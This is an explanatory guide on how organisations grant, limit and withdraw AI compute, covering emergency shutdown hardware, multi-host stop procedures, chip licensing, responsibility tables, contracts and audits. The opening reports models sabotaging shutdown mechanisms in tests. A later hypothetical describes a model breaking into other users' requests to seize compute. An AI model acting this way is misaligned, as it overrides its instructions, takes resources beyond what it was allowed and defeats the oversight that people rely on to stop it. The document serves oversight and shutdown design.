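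None of these steps depends on the model's cooperation. Perez reports that, in experiments, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task, even after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. In a benchmark of more realistic scenarios, models resisted in only about 16 per cent of cases. The high figures come from artificial tests, and Perez says nobody knows how common the behaviour is in real use. But even the lower figure is a good reason to cut compute from outside instead of telling the model to stop.

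Companies that sell access to models already document some of the milder steps for withdrawing it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, Anthropic's usage policy provides for throttling a customer, then suspending and finally terminating its access, and OpenAI gives notice before it retires a model. The survey rates four large providers as only partly meeting its criteria, which include a procedure for shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe.

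### What to save first

Perez warns that a power cut may corrupt or destroy the logs, which investigators need to find out what else a model did. The simplest protection is to send logs continuously to a separate account that the model can't alter with its credentials. An engineer can then cut the power without waiting for the logs to be copied.

Saving weights takes longer. Llama 3.1 405B fills 810 gigabytes, so copying it over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 11 minutes. This is seldom necessary for a model that only answers requests, because inference doesn't change the weights and the original file is still on disk. Training does change them, so a sudden stop loses all the work since the last saved copy. If 1,000 GPUs at an illustrative $4 an hour save a copy every hour, a sudden stop loses at most $4,000 of work, which is far too little to justify delaying an emergency stop.

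The contents of memory are harder to preserve. Eight H100s can hold up to 640 gigabytes of data in memory, including the cache built from recent prompts, and nearly all of it disappears within seconds of the power going off. If investigators want this data, the machine should stay on in isolation, provided nobody is in danger.

### Hardware that cuts power

Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that has its own network connection and runs on standby power, so it works even when the server is off or its operating system has frozen. An administrator can use it to request an orderly shutdown or to cut power to the processors immediately. Customers who rent servers usually have no access to it and have to use the cloud company's software instead.

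The same controller can turn the server back on, so anybody with its password can undo a withdrawal. The controller should be on a separate network that no AI agent can reach.

A power cap sets the most electricity that a chip or server may draw. The owner of an H100 can lower its limit from 700 watts to 350, which slows the chip, though often by much less than half. Caps are useful when a building is short of electricity or cooling. They do less against a harmful model, which will still produce the same answers, only later. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for a throttle inside the chip that the model cannot access, partly because stopping the whole chip also stops other workloads and not every threat requires a complete halt.

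A switched power distribution unit is a heavy-duty power strip whose outlets an administrator can turn off over the network. Turning off all of a server's outlets also cuts the standby power that its management controller uses. But servers usually have several power supplies on separate circuits so that a single fault won't stop them. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server has six and can run on four, so turning off two outlets may not stop it.

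Backup power causes the same difficulty for a whole building. When grid power fails, batteries run the machines for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators may have fuel for a day or more. A data centre is built to keep running through a loss of grid power, which an outsider might expect to shut it down.

An emergency power-off switch disconnects a room from its batteries and generators as well as the grid. Its main purpose is to protect people from fire and electric shock. Running machines lose power before they can close files, and restarting a large room can take many hours.

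### One rack in a shared building

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a recent design for large models, puts 72 GPUs in one rack and draws roughly 130 kilowatts at full load. The GPUs sit in 18 trays of four, and a single tray has enough memory to hold Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter.

Suppose a data centre has four halls, each with five rows of eight such racks. A cloud company rents out the trays separately, and one customer's model is misbehaving on one tray.

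| What the operator cuts | GPUs that stop | Power removed | GPUs stopped unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tray, through its management controller | 4 | About 7 kW | 0 |
| One rack | 72 | 130 kW | 68 |
| One row | 576 | 1.04 MW | 572 |
| One hall | 2,880 | 5.2 MW | 2,876 |
| The whole site | 11,520 | 20.8 MW | 11,516 |

The trays draw power from a shared metal bar at the back of the rack, so a switched power strip can't turn off a single tray. If the management controller fails, the operator has to pull the tray out by hand or cut power to the whole rack, interrupting service for up to 17 other customers.

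Cutting power to the whole row or hall is worse. A hospital group that rents the next rack to read X-rays would lose its service because of another customer's model, with no warning and possibly no explanation. At $4 per GPU-hour, stopping the other 2,876 GPUs in the hall would also waste about $11,500 of computing every hour, not counting the harm to customers.

The operator may not know which tray to stop. A cloud company can look up which customer rents each tray, but a landlord that leases out whole racks sees only a tenant's name and a meter reading. An emergency request should therefore identify the hall, row, rack and machine, because a technician facing 40 identical racks can't tell which one runs "the claims model".

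### Disconnection by the grid operator

Texas lets ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, order the disconnection of some data centres. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers electricity customers that can draw 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 31 December 2025 need equipment or procedures for cutting their load when ERCOT orders utilities to shed demand. The local utility normally carries out the order. In an energy emergency, ERCOT may also direct large sites with enough backup generation to switch to it or use less electricity.

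The hypothetical building above would fall outside this law. At 130 kilowatts per rack, and ignoring cooling, a site needs about 580 racks to draw 75 megawatts.

The law is meant to prevent an electricity shortage from becoming a blackout, regardless of what the computers are doing. ERCOT might cut off a data centre running payroll software during a heatwave, but a dangerous model gives it no reason to disconnect anyone on a mild day with plenty of power. A site can also relieve the grid by switching to its own generators, in which case the model keeps running.

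Although Senate Bill 6 is not an AI off-switch, it shows that a state can require a large electricity user to install disconnection equipment before it connects. A law on AI emergencies could copy that requirement, but it would need a different trigger and would have to cover the generators too. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that none of those in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

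### One model on three hosts

A developer might run a model on its own service, license it to a cloud company's managed model service, and give a bank a copy to run on its own machines. At 2 a.m. the developer finds a fault serious enough to justify stopping every copy. The times below are invented.

| Host | GPUs | Stops | Confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 800 | 02:04 | 02:10 |
| Cloud company | 180 | 02:35 | 02:50 |
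| Bank | 20 | 08:20 | 08:40 |

By 02:35, 98 per cent of the GPUs have stopped, and the average GPU stops after about 17 minutes. Neither figure helps if a single copy can do the damage. The last copy runs for six hours and 20 minutes because the developer's email reached an engineer at the bank who was asleep, and for another 20 minutes nobody outside the bank knows that it has stopped. The time to a confirmed stop is the largest of the three confirmation times:

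**Time to confirmed stop = max(developer, cloud company, bank) = 6 hours 40 minutes**

Until the bank replies, the developer should assume that the bank's copy is still running. The reply should cover every copy, including those on test servers and any backup in another region. The developer can check the cloud company's service itself by sending a request and confirming that it fails. For the bank's private copy, it probably has to rely on evidence from the bank, such as the scheduler's record of the job ending or a reading that shows the rack's power falling.

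The EU's AI Act would not fill this gap because, as Perez points out, its notification duties don't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. Perez proposes a plan, agreed before deployment, that would bind everyone whose cooperation is needed to stop the system. A direct phone line would be simpler and would have helped the bank, though the one O'Brien and colleagues suggest would connect governments with the companies that supply compute.

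Several copies may also be part of one activity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping one copy ends the wider activity only if the others depend on it or somebody can stop them too. If 20 agents share a list of tasks and one stops, the other 19 may take over its work.

How easily a model can be shut down depends more on the number of hosts than on the model's size. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down a system is fairly straightforward while it stays inside data centres, but it is unclear whether anybody could stop one that had spread across personal computers. The paper lists last resorts for further research, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid, which would itself do enormous harm.

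Withdrawing compute can still help contain open-weight models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that running them at scale takes specialised hardware, usually in large clusters that most people can't afford, so there is somewhere to intervene. That would change if people learned to run large models across thousands of private machines with no central operator. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes containment the first aim of a response, and counts a system as contained if it survives but can't operate freely. This is a sensible goal for leaked weights, because destroying every copy of a file is usually impossible.

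### Software that starts the model again

Failover software moves a service to other machines when the first ones fail. It can't distinguish a fault from a deliberate shutdown, so if an engineer stops a model in Virginia, the software may start it in Ohio a minute later, as configured.

Several other mechanisms can have the same effect:

- a program that restarts any model server that stops answering;
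- a scaling rule with a minimum above zero;
- a server setting that turns the machine on when electricity returns;
- an application that switches to a second host if the first returns an error.

The engineer has to disable any restart rules before stopping anything, and should check again an hour later. Testing the full sequence on a quiet weekend also helps, because old restart rules are easy to forget.

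Removing restart software would make ordinary failures much worse. The solution is a setting that marks a shutdown as deliberate, which every restart program checks first. Carlucci and colleagues go further in their safety requirements. If a system can no longer be shut down safely, it must regain that capability before it does any more safety-relevant work. If shutdown has already failed and caused losses, they would have the operator terminate the machines, isolate the network or revoke credentials.

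### When nobody with authority is awake

In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a user asks a model to design a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model breaks into other users' requests without permission and makes their copies of the model work on the drug.

Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15 per cent of answers have nothing to do with the question. Users mark more than 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, which triggers an automatic rule that cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. By 5 a.m., the security team works out that somebody has tampered with the requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking them.

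The case works because the plan already gives the team leader that power. But the essential customers kept receiving corrupted answers after the automatic cut, an almost inevitable result of making an exception for important users.

One person should be able to stop a model, but restarting it should require two people. A mistaken shutdown is expensive but usually recoverable. O'Brien and colleagues note that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it, and that Amazon similarly lets customer-service staff withdraw a faulty product.

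Wider authority makes false alarms and impersonation more likely. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator's rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command should require a proper credential and go to the software that controls the machines, never to the model as a message.

### People who depend on the model

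A stop also harms people who did nothing wrong. The US government's export-law order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred only foreign nationals. According to a news report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply. That was too little time to build a way to sort users by nationality. Anthropic did not already have one, so it suspended access for everybody, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

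For a hospital, losing a model for 18 days could be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree on a fallback beforehand, such as an earlier model, simpler software or human staff. They would also let some customers keep access when everyone else loses it. But in another of their hypothetical cases, the developer rejects that exception because attackers could break into the hospital's account and keep using the model.

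The hospital therefore needs a fallback that doesn't use the model. Perez suggests a legal duty to maintain a minimum level of service, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, but not to restore everything. That standard is realistic only if nurses still practise sorting patients without the model. An older model from the same developer is a weaker fallback because it may share the fault or run on the same machines.

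### Chips that stop unless somebody renews permission

Every control described so far needs a host, tenant or utility willing to use it. An owner who wants to keep a dangerous model running can ignore an order to shut it down. Several researchers have therefore proposed chips that work only while they hold a valid licence, a digitally signed message that allows a certain amount of time or computing. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down.

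*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a licence would work better than a remote stop signal because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal. Blocking a licence would only make the chip's permission to run expire sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which the licence could carry the chip's identity and an expiry date, and a regulator or the other party to a treaty could sign it. The licence could arrive on a physical drive, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

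Licensing is a slow way to stop a model in an emergency. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 69 hours to use up an allowance of 10^20 operations. If the regulator decided to stop the chip just after renewing its licence, the model could run for almost three more days. An allowance of one hour would cut that delay to an hour, but a fault at the licensing office that lasted longer would cut off every hospital and bank that used the chips.

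#### Aguirre's two limits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, wants governments to use such controls to prevent superintelligence, which he thinks nobody could control. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes capping the computation that goes into a model, mainly its training, at 10^27 operations, and the computation used to run it at 10^20 operations a second.

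Both limits are very high, and a bank with eight GPUs would never come near either. At the sustained rate above, 100,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to perform 10^27 operations. An H100's top speed is roughly 10^15 operations a second, so it would also take about 100,000 of them to reach the limit for inference. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic leased from SpaceX, has more than twice that many GPUs.

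Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sets out a sequence in which the US government would first request a pause in any training that might exceed the limit. Within about a year, hardware in any cluster capable of 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on the cluster's activity along with its requests for more computing. The governor could turn the model off by withholding permission. Later, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would set up an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, which could lower or raise the limits.

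Aguirre's plan would require authorisation for compute more directly than any law described so far, because someone outside the company would have to keep approving the use of that compute. But it is designed for the largest systems in the world, so it would do nothing about a faulty claims model running on 16 GPUs.

#### Who would hold the keys

Whoever holds the secret key that signs licences decides which chips run. The holder could be the manufacturer, a national regulator or an international agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours a central authority that renews each chip's allowance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) allows for a design in which several parties must agree before a chip runs. A licence from any one of several governments would be enough under one option in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

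If a chip's licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* key holders, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them must refuse to sign in order to stop the chip. For a given number of key holders, requiring more signatures therefore makes the chip easier to stop.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Refusals needed to stop the chip | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One lenient government keeps a dangerous model running |
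| 3 | 3 | Three governments could act together against the other two |
| 5 | 1 | One hostile government stops everybody's chips |

#### What exists in 2026

Aguirre says that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version, and that companies have long locked and unlocked processor features remotely. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is much more cautious. He classifies on-chip metering as still needing research and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. He also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop it, and another four years to make it widespread. If they began now, licensed chips would become common between about 2032 and 2034.

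The two accounts differ partly because they use different standards of security. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, which a company could adapt fairly cheaply. But engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. The counters would therefore work only if the owner was willing to be metered, and licences are needed because some owners aren't.

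*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is aimed at that owner and proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each new chip. According to Ansari, each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use fewer than 400 million, under half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion, so space on the chip is not the obstacle.

#### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that governments could abuse the scheme. A government that controlled renewals could switch off a rival country's data centres, or threaten to, and a company in a dispute with its regulator could lose its computing before a court heard the case. Requiring only one signature out of five for renewal would protect against this, but it would also let a single government keep a dangerous model running. No arrangement of keys can prevent wrongful shutdowns without also making justified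 ones harder, so the scheme would still need a fast appeal process and some agreement about what counts as an emergency.

A thief who copied the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and the off-switch would stop working. Splitting the key among several holders makes theft harder. But in the design with thousands of blocks, the key that checks licences sits in memory that nobody can rewrite, so if the signing key leaked, the owner might have to replace the chips. Conversely, an attacker who disabled the licensing office could shut down thousands of data centres as their allowances ran out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips could always allow a basic set of safe actions, so that a failed renewal wouldn't stop everything.

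Ansari responds to the worry about tampering by arguing that the hardware should reveal interference, as the seals used in nuclear inspections do, but need not make it impossible. That is easier to achieve, and it may be enough for a treaty between governments that can inspect each other. It is less useful in an emergency, because an inspector can learn from a broken seal what happened, but the seal doesn't stop the model.

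The third objection is that licensing would concentrate power over computing in very few hands. Aguirre replies that the controls would affect only a handful of large companies, that the governor could receive usage data without seeing a customer's data or models, and that the software could be open to inspection. This addresses privacy fairly well but not the concentration of power, since a governor without access to a customer's work could still refuse to renew the licence. Aguirre also concedes that as chips get faster, a limit fixed in operations per second will cover ever smaller clusters, perhaps eventually single GPUs. Unless somebody raised the limit, controls meant for a few large companies would gradually apply to everyone.

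## Writing down who authorises what, and checking it

Chips that need a licence to run are years away. For now, granting or withdrawing compute depends on things such as a login, a phone number and a manager's agreement. An organisation can write most of this down on one page, but somebody has to check that the page is accurate.

### The responsibility table

The table has a row for each decision (granting, increasing and withdrawing compute) and a column for each hosting arrangement. Every cell lists who decides, who carries out the decision, who must hear about it and who stands in when the decider is away.

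Project managers use a similar chart, the RACI matrix, to record who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. It has no entry for a deputy, which is a serious omission for compute because someone may need to authorise it overnight, when the accountable executive is usually unavailable.

Suppose the insurance company with the claims model also uses a model to answer policyholders' questions on its website. Its table might look like this, though the real version would also give a name and phone number beside each job title.

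| | Developer's service | Managed model service | Rented machines | Own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grant** | Decides: head of customer service. Carries out: account administrator. Told: finance. Stands in: operations director. | Decides: head of customer service. Carries out: platform engineer. Told: finance. Stands in: operations director. | Decides: operations director. Carries out: platform engineer. Told: fraud team. Stands in: finance director. |
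| **Increase** | Decides: head of customer service, then the developer. Carries out: developer. Told: finance. Stands in: operations director. | Decides: head of customer service, then the cloud company. Carries out: cloud company. Told: finance. Stands in: operations director. | Decides: head of customer service, then the cloud company. Carries out: platform engineer. Told: finance. Stands in: operations director. | Decides: operations director. Carries out: platform engineer. Told: fraud team. Stands in: finance director. |
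| **Withdraw** | Decides: duty engineer. Carries out: duty engineer. Told: call-centre manager. Stands in: second duty engineer. | Decides: duty engineer. Carries out: duty engineer, or the site technician if remote control fails. Told: call-centre manager and fraud team. Stands in: second duty engineer. |

The head of customer service decides wherever there is a bill, because that department pays it. The cloud company decides separately whether to grant an increase, but on rented machines it needs to do so only if the request exceeds the quota. The insurer's own machines produce no monthly bill, but giving customer service more GPUs leaves fewer for the fraud team, which shares the server. The operations director, who is in charge of both teams, therefore decides.

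The duty engineer can withdraw compute without asking anyone. The call-centre manager has to be told immediately, because policyholders who can't get an answer on the website will phone instead.

Whoever approves a grant in the usual approver's absence should not also carry it out. If the platform engineer deputised for the operations director, the engineer could take four GPUs without anyone else's approval whenever the director was on holiday.

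### Moving the model from one host to another

The insurer starts on a managed model service, with a standing approval for $15,000 of tokens a month. A year later, it moves the model to four rented GPUs. At an illustrative $4 an hour each, they cost about $11,500 for a 30-day month. The year after that, it moves the model to its own eight-GPU server.

Each column of the table has 12 entries, and the first move changes only two of them. The platform engineer replaces the account administrator for grants and the cloud company for increases. The second move changes eight entries. For both grants and increases, the insurer has a new decider, a new deputy and a different team to inform. For withdrawals, the insurer adds the site technician and the fraud team.

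The duty engineer decides on withdrawals under every hosting arrangement, so it is easy to miss that the job has changed. On the managed service, the engineer revokes the application's key. On rented machines, the engineer needs permission to stop machines and to change the scaling rule that would replace them. On the insurer's own server, the engineer needs the password to the management controller and the technician's phone number. If nobody updates these permissions, the table will name the right person, but the engineer won't be able to stop the model.

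The approval also needs a new unit, because the insurer doesn't pay per token on a server it owns. Instead of "$15,000 of tokens a month", the operations director might approve "four of the eight GPUs until 30 June".

After each move, somebody has to close the old arrangement. If the insurer leaves the old key active, a thief or a forgotten test program could still spend $15,000 a month on the managed service, and the people who used to check that bill would have stopped.

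### The AI Controls Matrix

A company can start from the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of measures for running AI securely. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry organisation that publishes security guidance, maintains it. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in version 1.0. It comes with separate guidelines for five roles: model provider, application provider, orchestrated service provider, AI customer and cloud service provider.

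One company can have several of these roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) define an application provider as a company that builds AI applications on top of models for end users. The insurer fits that description and is also an AI customer. If it hosted the model on its own server, it would also have to do the work that the matrix assigns to a cloud service provider.

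The controls closest to compute approval leave much of it unassigned.

| Control | What it covers | What the insurer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and Resource Planning | Having enough capacity for the performance the business needs | Who may use that capacity, and up to what limit |
| Authorization Mechanisms | Requests for permissions, and their approval | How much compute a permission allows |
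| Agent Access Restriction | Which tools an AI agent may use | How many machines an agent may start with a permitted tool |
| Human supervision | Human review of high-impact decisions, outputs and changes | Who may take away the model's compute |

The capacity planning guidance in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* is mainly about avoiding shortages. It recommends forecasting demand, setting up automated scaling, preparing for surges and checking that contracts cover performance and scalability. A company could do all of this and still have a quota of 64 GPUs when its managers had approved only 16. The guidelines do recommend a RACI matrix, but for moving data between services.

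The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) come closer to requiring an approver. Under these guidelines, auditors should verify that senior management or a governance body approves the host's capacity plans and scaling procedures. But these plans cover the host's whole service, so an executive can approve them without considering whether the insurer's website needs four GPUs.

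The control on agents restricts them to the tools they need, which could mean withholding the tool that starts machines. But its audit steps for cloud providers concern user consent and identity mapping, apparently because of an editing mistake. An auditor who followed them literally would not check what any agent could do.

Under the auditing guidelines, administrators' privileges should last for a limited time and require several steps of approval. This approval process suits grants well but not withdrawals, which one person should be able to make alone. The guidelines also provide for "break-glass" access, which somebody can use immediately in an emergency and explain afterwards. The insurer should give its duty engineers this access and, where the software allows, limit it to stopping machines.

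For shutdown, Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists controls titled "Model Failure" and "Incident Response Testing". A shutdown drill would fit under the second, provided the insurer writes down who runs the drill and how quickly the model has to stop.

The Secure Controls Framework, another catalogue, has a control that is closer to a compute limit. *Resource Limiting* calls for automatic limits on an AI system's energy, processing capacity and spending, but its description doesn't specify who sets the limits or who may raise them. The insurer could adopt the wording and add the job titles of the people who do each.

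Completing the AI Controls Matrix would not prove that the insurer complied with the law. Bregkou reports that 85 of the 247 controls have no equivalent in the EU's AI Act, 112 have a partial one and 50 have a full one. A compliance officer needs to know whether the matrix covers everything in the Act, but this comparison shows only how far the matrix goes beyond it.

The matrix may eventually cover emergencies in more detail. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance began work on its *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, which will add controls for failures that could cause catastrophic harm. The alliance plans pilot audits in 2027 and expects to finish the annex that December.

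### Shared-responsibility models

Cloud companies have long published charts showing which security tasks belong to them and which to the customer. Microsoft has one for AI, with three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use that application. Who handles which tasks depends on what the customer buys.

| Arrangement | What the customer secures, according to Microsoft |
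|---|---|
| Finished software, such as Copilot | Its use of the service and its data |
| Managed platform | Its own application and the use of it |
| Rented infrastructure | Its models, data and applications |
| Its own data centre | Everything |

The first three rows come from a Microsoft summary of the AI version. The fourth comes from Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, which states that an organisation using only its own hardware and software is "100 percent responsible" for security and compliance.

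Microsoft's general rule is that whoever performs a task is responsible for its security. This works well for tasks that somebody already performs, such as locking the data centre or managing passwords, but it doesn't help with approving compute, where the usual problem is that nobody has the task. The description of the three layers doesn't mention approving compute, quotas or shutdown.

Microsoft also recommends that customers start with finished software, because that leaves them with the least to secure. The advice is sound for a company without specialists, but following it means giving up most of the control points.

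An early proposal, Manral's *Generative AI* (2023), shows what can go wrong when someone fills in such a chart without checking who controls what. It divides responsibilities between companies that provide AI services and those that use them. For rented infrastructure, the provider supplies the GPUs, but the user is responsible for the security of the "physical and virtual infrastructure". The insurer renting the GPUs cannot lock a cloud company's building in Virginia. A simple way to catch this mistake is to write beside each duty the action that would fulfil it, such as "revokes the key" or "opens the breaker". If the party assigned the duty can't perform that action, the duty belongs to somebody else.

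In a comparison published by ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, the model's developer is like a car manufacturer, the company that builds a service on the model is like a dealer or rental firm, and the customer is like the driver. The company that builds the service has to obey the developer's terms and pass them on to its customers.

With its customer-service model, the insurer is like the rental firm and its policyholders are like the drivers. If one policyholder used the website's chat box to write malicious software, the developer might suspend the insurer's access, and thousands of other policyholders would lose the service. The insurer therefore needs a way to block one policyholder quickly, and a person on duty who is authorised to use it.

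### Terms to put in the contract

An internal table doesn't bind an outside company. If the insurer's page includes "cloud company's emergency desk, 15 minutes" and the contract doesn't, the cloud company hasn't agreed to it. The contract should cover at least these points.

| Term | What the insurer should ask for |
|---|---|
| Limits | A maximum number of tokens or machines, which software enforces by blocking further use |
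| Approvers | A list of the people whose requests for an increase the host will accept, and a way to remove a leaver the same day |
| Notice | A minimum period before the host retires a model or withdraws machines, with warnings to a shared address and a phone number |
| Suspension | The permitted reasons, a duty to suspend the smallest part that solves the problem, and a named contact for appeals |
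| Subcontracted hosts | The name of every company that runs the machines, notice of any change, and the same duty to stop |
| Logs | Records of who started, enlarged and stopped what, which the insurer can still read during a suspension |
| Cost of unauthorised use | The point at which the insurer stops paying for machines it has reported |
| Shutdown tests | At least one joint test a year, including a call to the host's emergency desk |

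The insurer should ask the company it pays to promise a single time limit for a stop, covering the whole chain of hosts. Otherwise, if a managed service runs on another company's machines and each company promises to act within 30 minutes, the insurer could wait an hour.

It helps to calculate the cost of unauthorised use before negotiating who pays for it. Suppose a thief starts 200 GPUs at $4 an hour each, or $800 an hour in total. The insurer reports the theft after three hours, and the host takes another five to stop the machines. If the insurer has to pay for all activity in its account, as under AWS's standard agreement, it owes $6,400. If its liability ends 30 minutes after the report, it owes $2,800, and the host has a reason to act faster.

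The host's own administrators are easy to overlook when listing approvers. One control in the AI Controls Matrix provides for customers to take part in granting agreed high-risk privileges, and the Cloud Security Alliance expects auditors to test whether they do. The insurer could reasonably ask that no host employee raise the insurer's quota unless someone on the list requests it.

A medium-sized insurer will not get all of this from a large cloud company, which sells to most customers on standard terms. It should still write down which items on the list it failed to get. For example, if the host may suspend the account without warning, the call centre has to be ready to take the questions. If the host won't accept a list of approvers, the insurer can set permissions in its own account to restrict who can request an increase.

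### Authority to act and liability for the result

The responsibility table records operational authority, meaning who may act. Different rules determine who is legally liable for harm, and a company that confuses authority with liability can make mistakes in both.

A contract can move liability between the companies that sign it. For example, the cloud company might agree to reimburse the insurer up to $500,000 if it fails to stop a machine within 30 minutes of a request. But if the model sends one policyholder's medical details to another, and keeps doing so for six hours because the cloud company doesn't answer, the data-protection regulator and both policyholders will still hold the insurer to its own duties. The insurer may recover some money from the cloud company afterwards, although some legal systems don't let a company pass on a regulator's fine.

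The same applies to a deployer's duties under the AI Act. An insurer that hires a contractor to monitor a high-risk system at night is still the deployer.

Authority without liability can also be useful. A duty engineer who expects to pay for a mistaken shutdown, or to lose their job over it, will hesitate. The insurer should state in writing that it won't discipline anyone for stopping the model in good faith, even if the alarm is false. If four hours without the website's chat service cost $20,000 in extra call-centre staff, the insurer should bear that cost because it chose to depend on the model.

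### Tracing twenty allocations

An audit can show whether people follow the table. Suppose the insurer had 400 allocations in the past quarter across its cloud accounts and its own server, counting each grant of machines or tokens to a person, program or project as one allocation.

1. **List the allocations** from the cloud bills, the activity logs and the server's scheduler. The approval records are the wrong place to start, because an unapproved allocation won't be in them.
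2. **Choose 20 at random**, and check the five largest separately in case the sample misses them.
3. **Trace each one** to a person who approved it, a limit, a purpose and an end date.
4. **Compare actual use** with the limit and the purpose.
5. **Compare the approvers** with the personnel department's list of people who have left, including the dates.

A sample of twenty allocations is enough to find a common fault but not a rare one. If a share *p* of all allocations has a fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes no faulty ones is about (1 − *p*)^*n*.

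| Share of allocations with a fault | Chance that a sample of 20 contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 99% |

If all 20 sampled allocations are in order, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 14 per cent of all allocations have faults. To bring that figure below 5 per cent, the auditor would have to check 59 allocations and find no faults.

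The insurer's sample might produce this result.

| Finding | Allocations |
|---|---|
| A current employee approved it, and use stayed within the limit | 14 |
| The approver has since left | 1 |
| The approval is dated nine days after the approver left | 1 |
| The project used 12 GPUs with approval for eight | 1 |
| Somebody approved it through a shared administrator login | 1 |
| No approval exists | 2 |

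Six of the 20, or 30 per cent, have a fault. The sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. The auditor should therefore report that the problem is common, not that exactly 120 of the 400 allocations are faulty.

The kind of fault matters more than the number of faults. The approval dated after the approver left is the most urgent, because somebody either used a former employee's login or falsified the record. The security team should close the login that day and check what else it was used for. The other leaver's approval was valid when given, but the project needs a new owner, who should confirm that the project still needs the machines.

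One of the two allocations with no approval is an engineer's test that cost $3. The other is four GPUs that have run for 90 days at a cost of $34,560, and nobody recognises them. The auditor should ask every team about the GPUs, and the insurer should stop them if no owner comes forward by a fixed date.

For the project with 12 GPUs, somebody should approve the extra four or lower the quota to eight. The mismatch suggests that other quotas may not match their approvals either, so the whole account is worth checking. The shared login needs replacing with personal ones, because the insurer can't tell which of several administrators made the decision.

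Before the audit, the insurer should decide what counts as failure, or it will be tempted to excuse whatever turns up. A sensible rule would be that the insurer fails if the audit finds any approval dated after the approver left, or any unapproved allocation that costs more than $1,000. The insurer fails on both grounds. It should correct the faults, then draw a new sample three months later.

The AI Controls Matrix requires access reviews at least once a year, which is not often enough for expensive machines. If an approver left the day after a review, four GPUs could run for another year without an owner and cost about $140,000. Checking approvals every month against a list of staff who have left takes a few minutes and would catch most of these cases.

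### Timing a shutdown drill

Tracing allocations tests how computing power is granted and increased, but testing its withdrawal requires someone to stop the model. The insurer sets a target of 30 minutes from the alert to a confirmed stop. The auditor chooses a quiet night for the test and doesn't tell the duty engineer which one. The call centre knows which week the test will take place, so it can have enough staff.

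| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The auditor sends the alert | |
| 02:11 | The duty engineer answers | 11 |
| 02:19 | The engineer logs in, after resetting an expired password | 8 |
| 02:24 | The engineer orders the machines to stop | 5 |
| 02:52 | The engineer confirms that nothing is running | 28 |

The drill took 52 minutes, 22 more than the insurer's target of 30. The longest delay came after the order to stop, because a scaling rule restarted two machines and the engineer needed time to find the rule. If the machines had stayed off and confirmation had taken three minutes, the drill would have taken 27 minutes and met the target. The shutdown sequence is therefore the first thing to fix, and the password is the second.

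A successful drill shows only that one engineer could stop the model that night. The insurer should repeat it with a different engineer, and at least once with the first engineer's phone switched off, to find out whether the deputy answers. It should also run a drill after every change of host, because the engineer's permissions change even though the name in the table stays the same.

A drill on a copy of the model, run on a spare machine, is cheaper and doesn't interrupt customers. It tests the login and the commands, but not whether the call centre can cope or whether the live scaling rule will interfere. For a customer-service model, a quarterly drill on a copy and a yearly one on the live service would be a reasonable compromise. A hospital that relies on a model to sort emergency patients would need a working fallback before trying a live drill.

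On the managed service, the engineer's part is shorter. The engineer revokes the key, sends the model a question and confirms that the request fails. This shows that the insurer can cut off its own access, but not how quickly the cloud company would stop the model if the insurer's administrators were locked out of their account. The joint test in the contract should therefore start with the administrators locked out.
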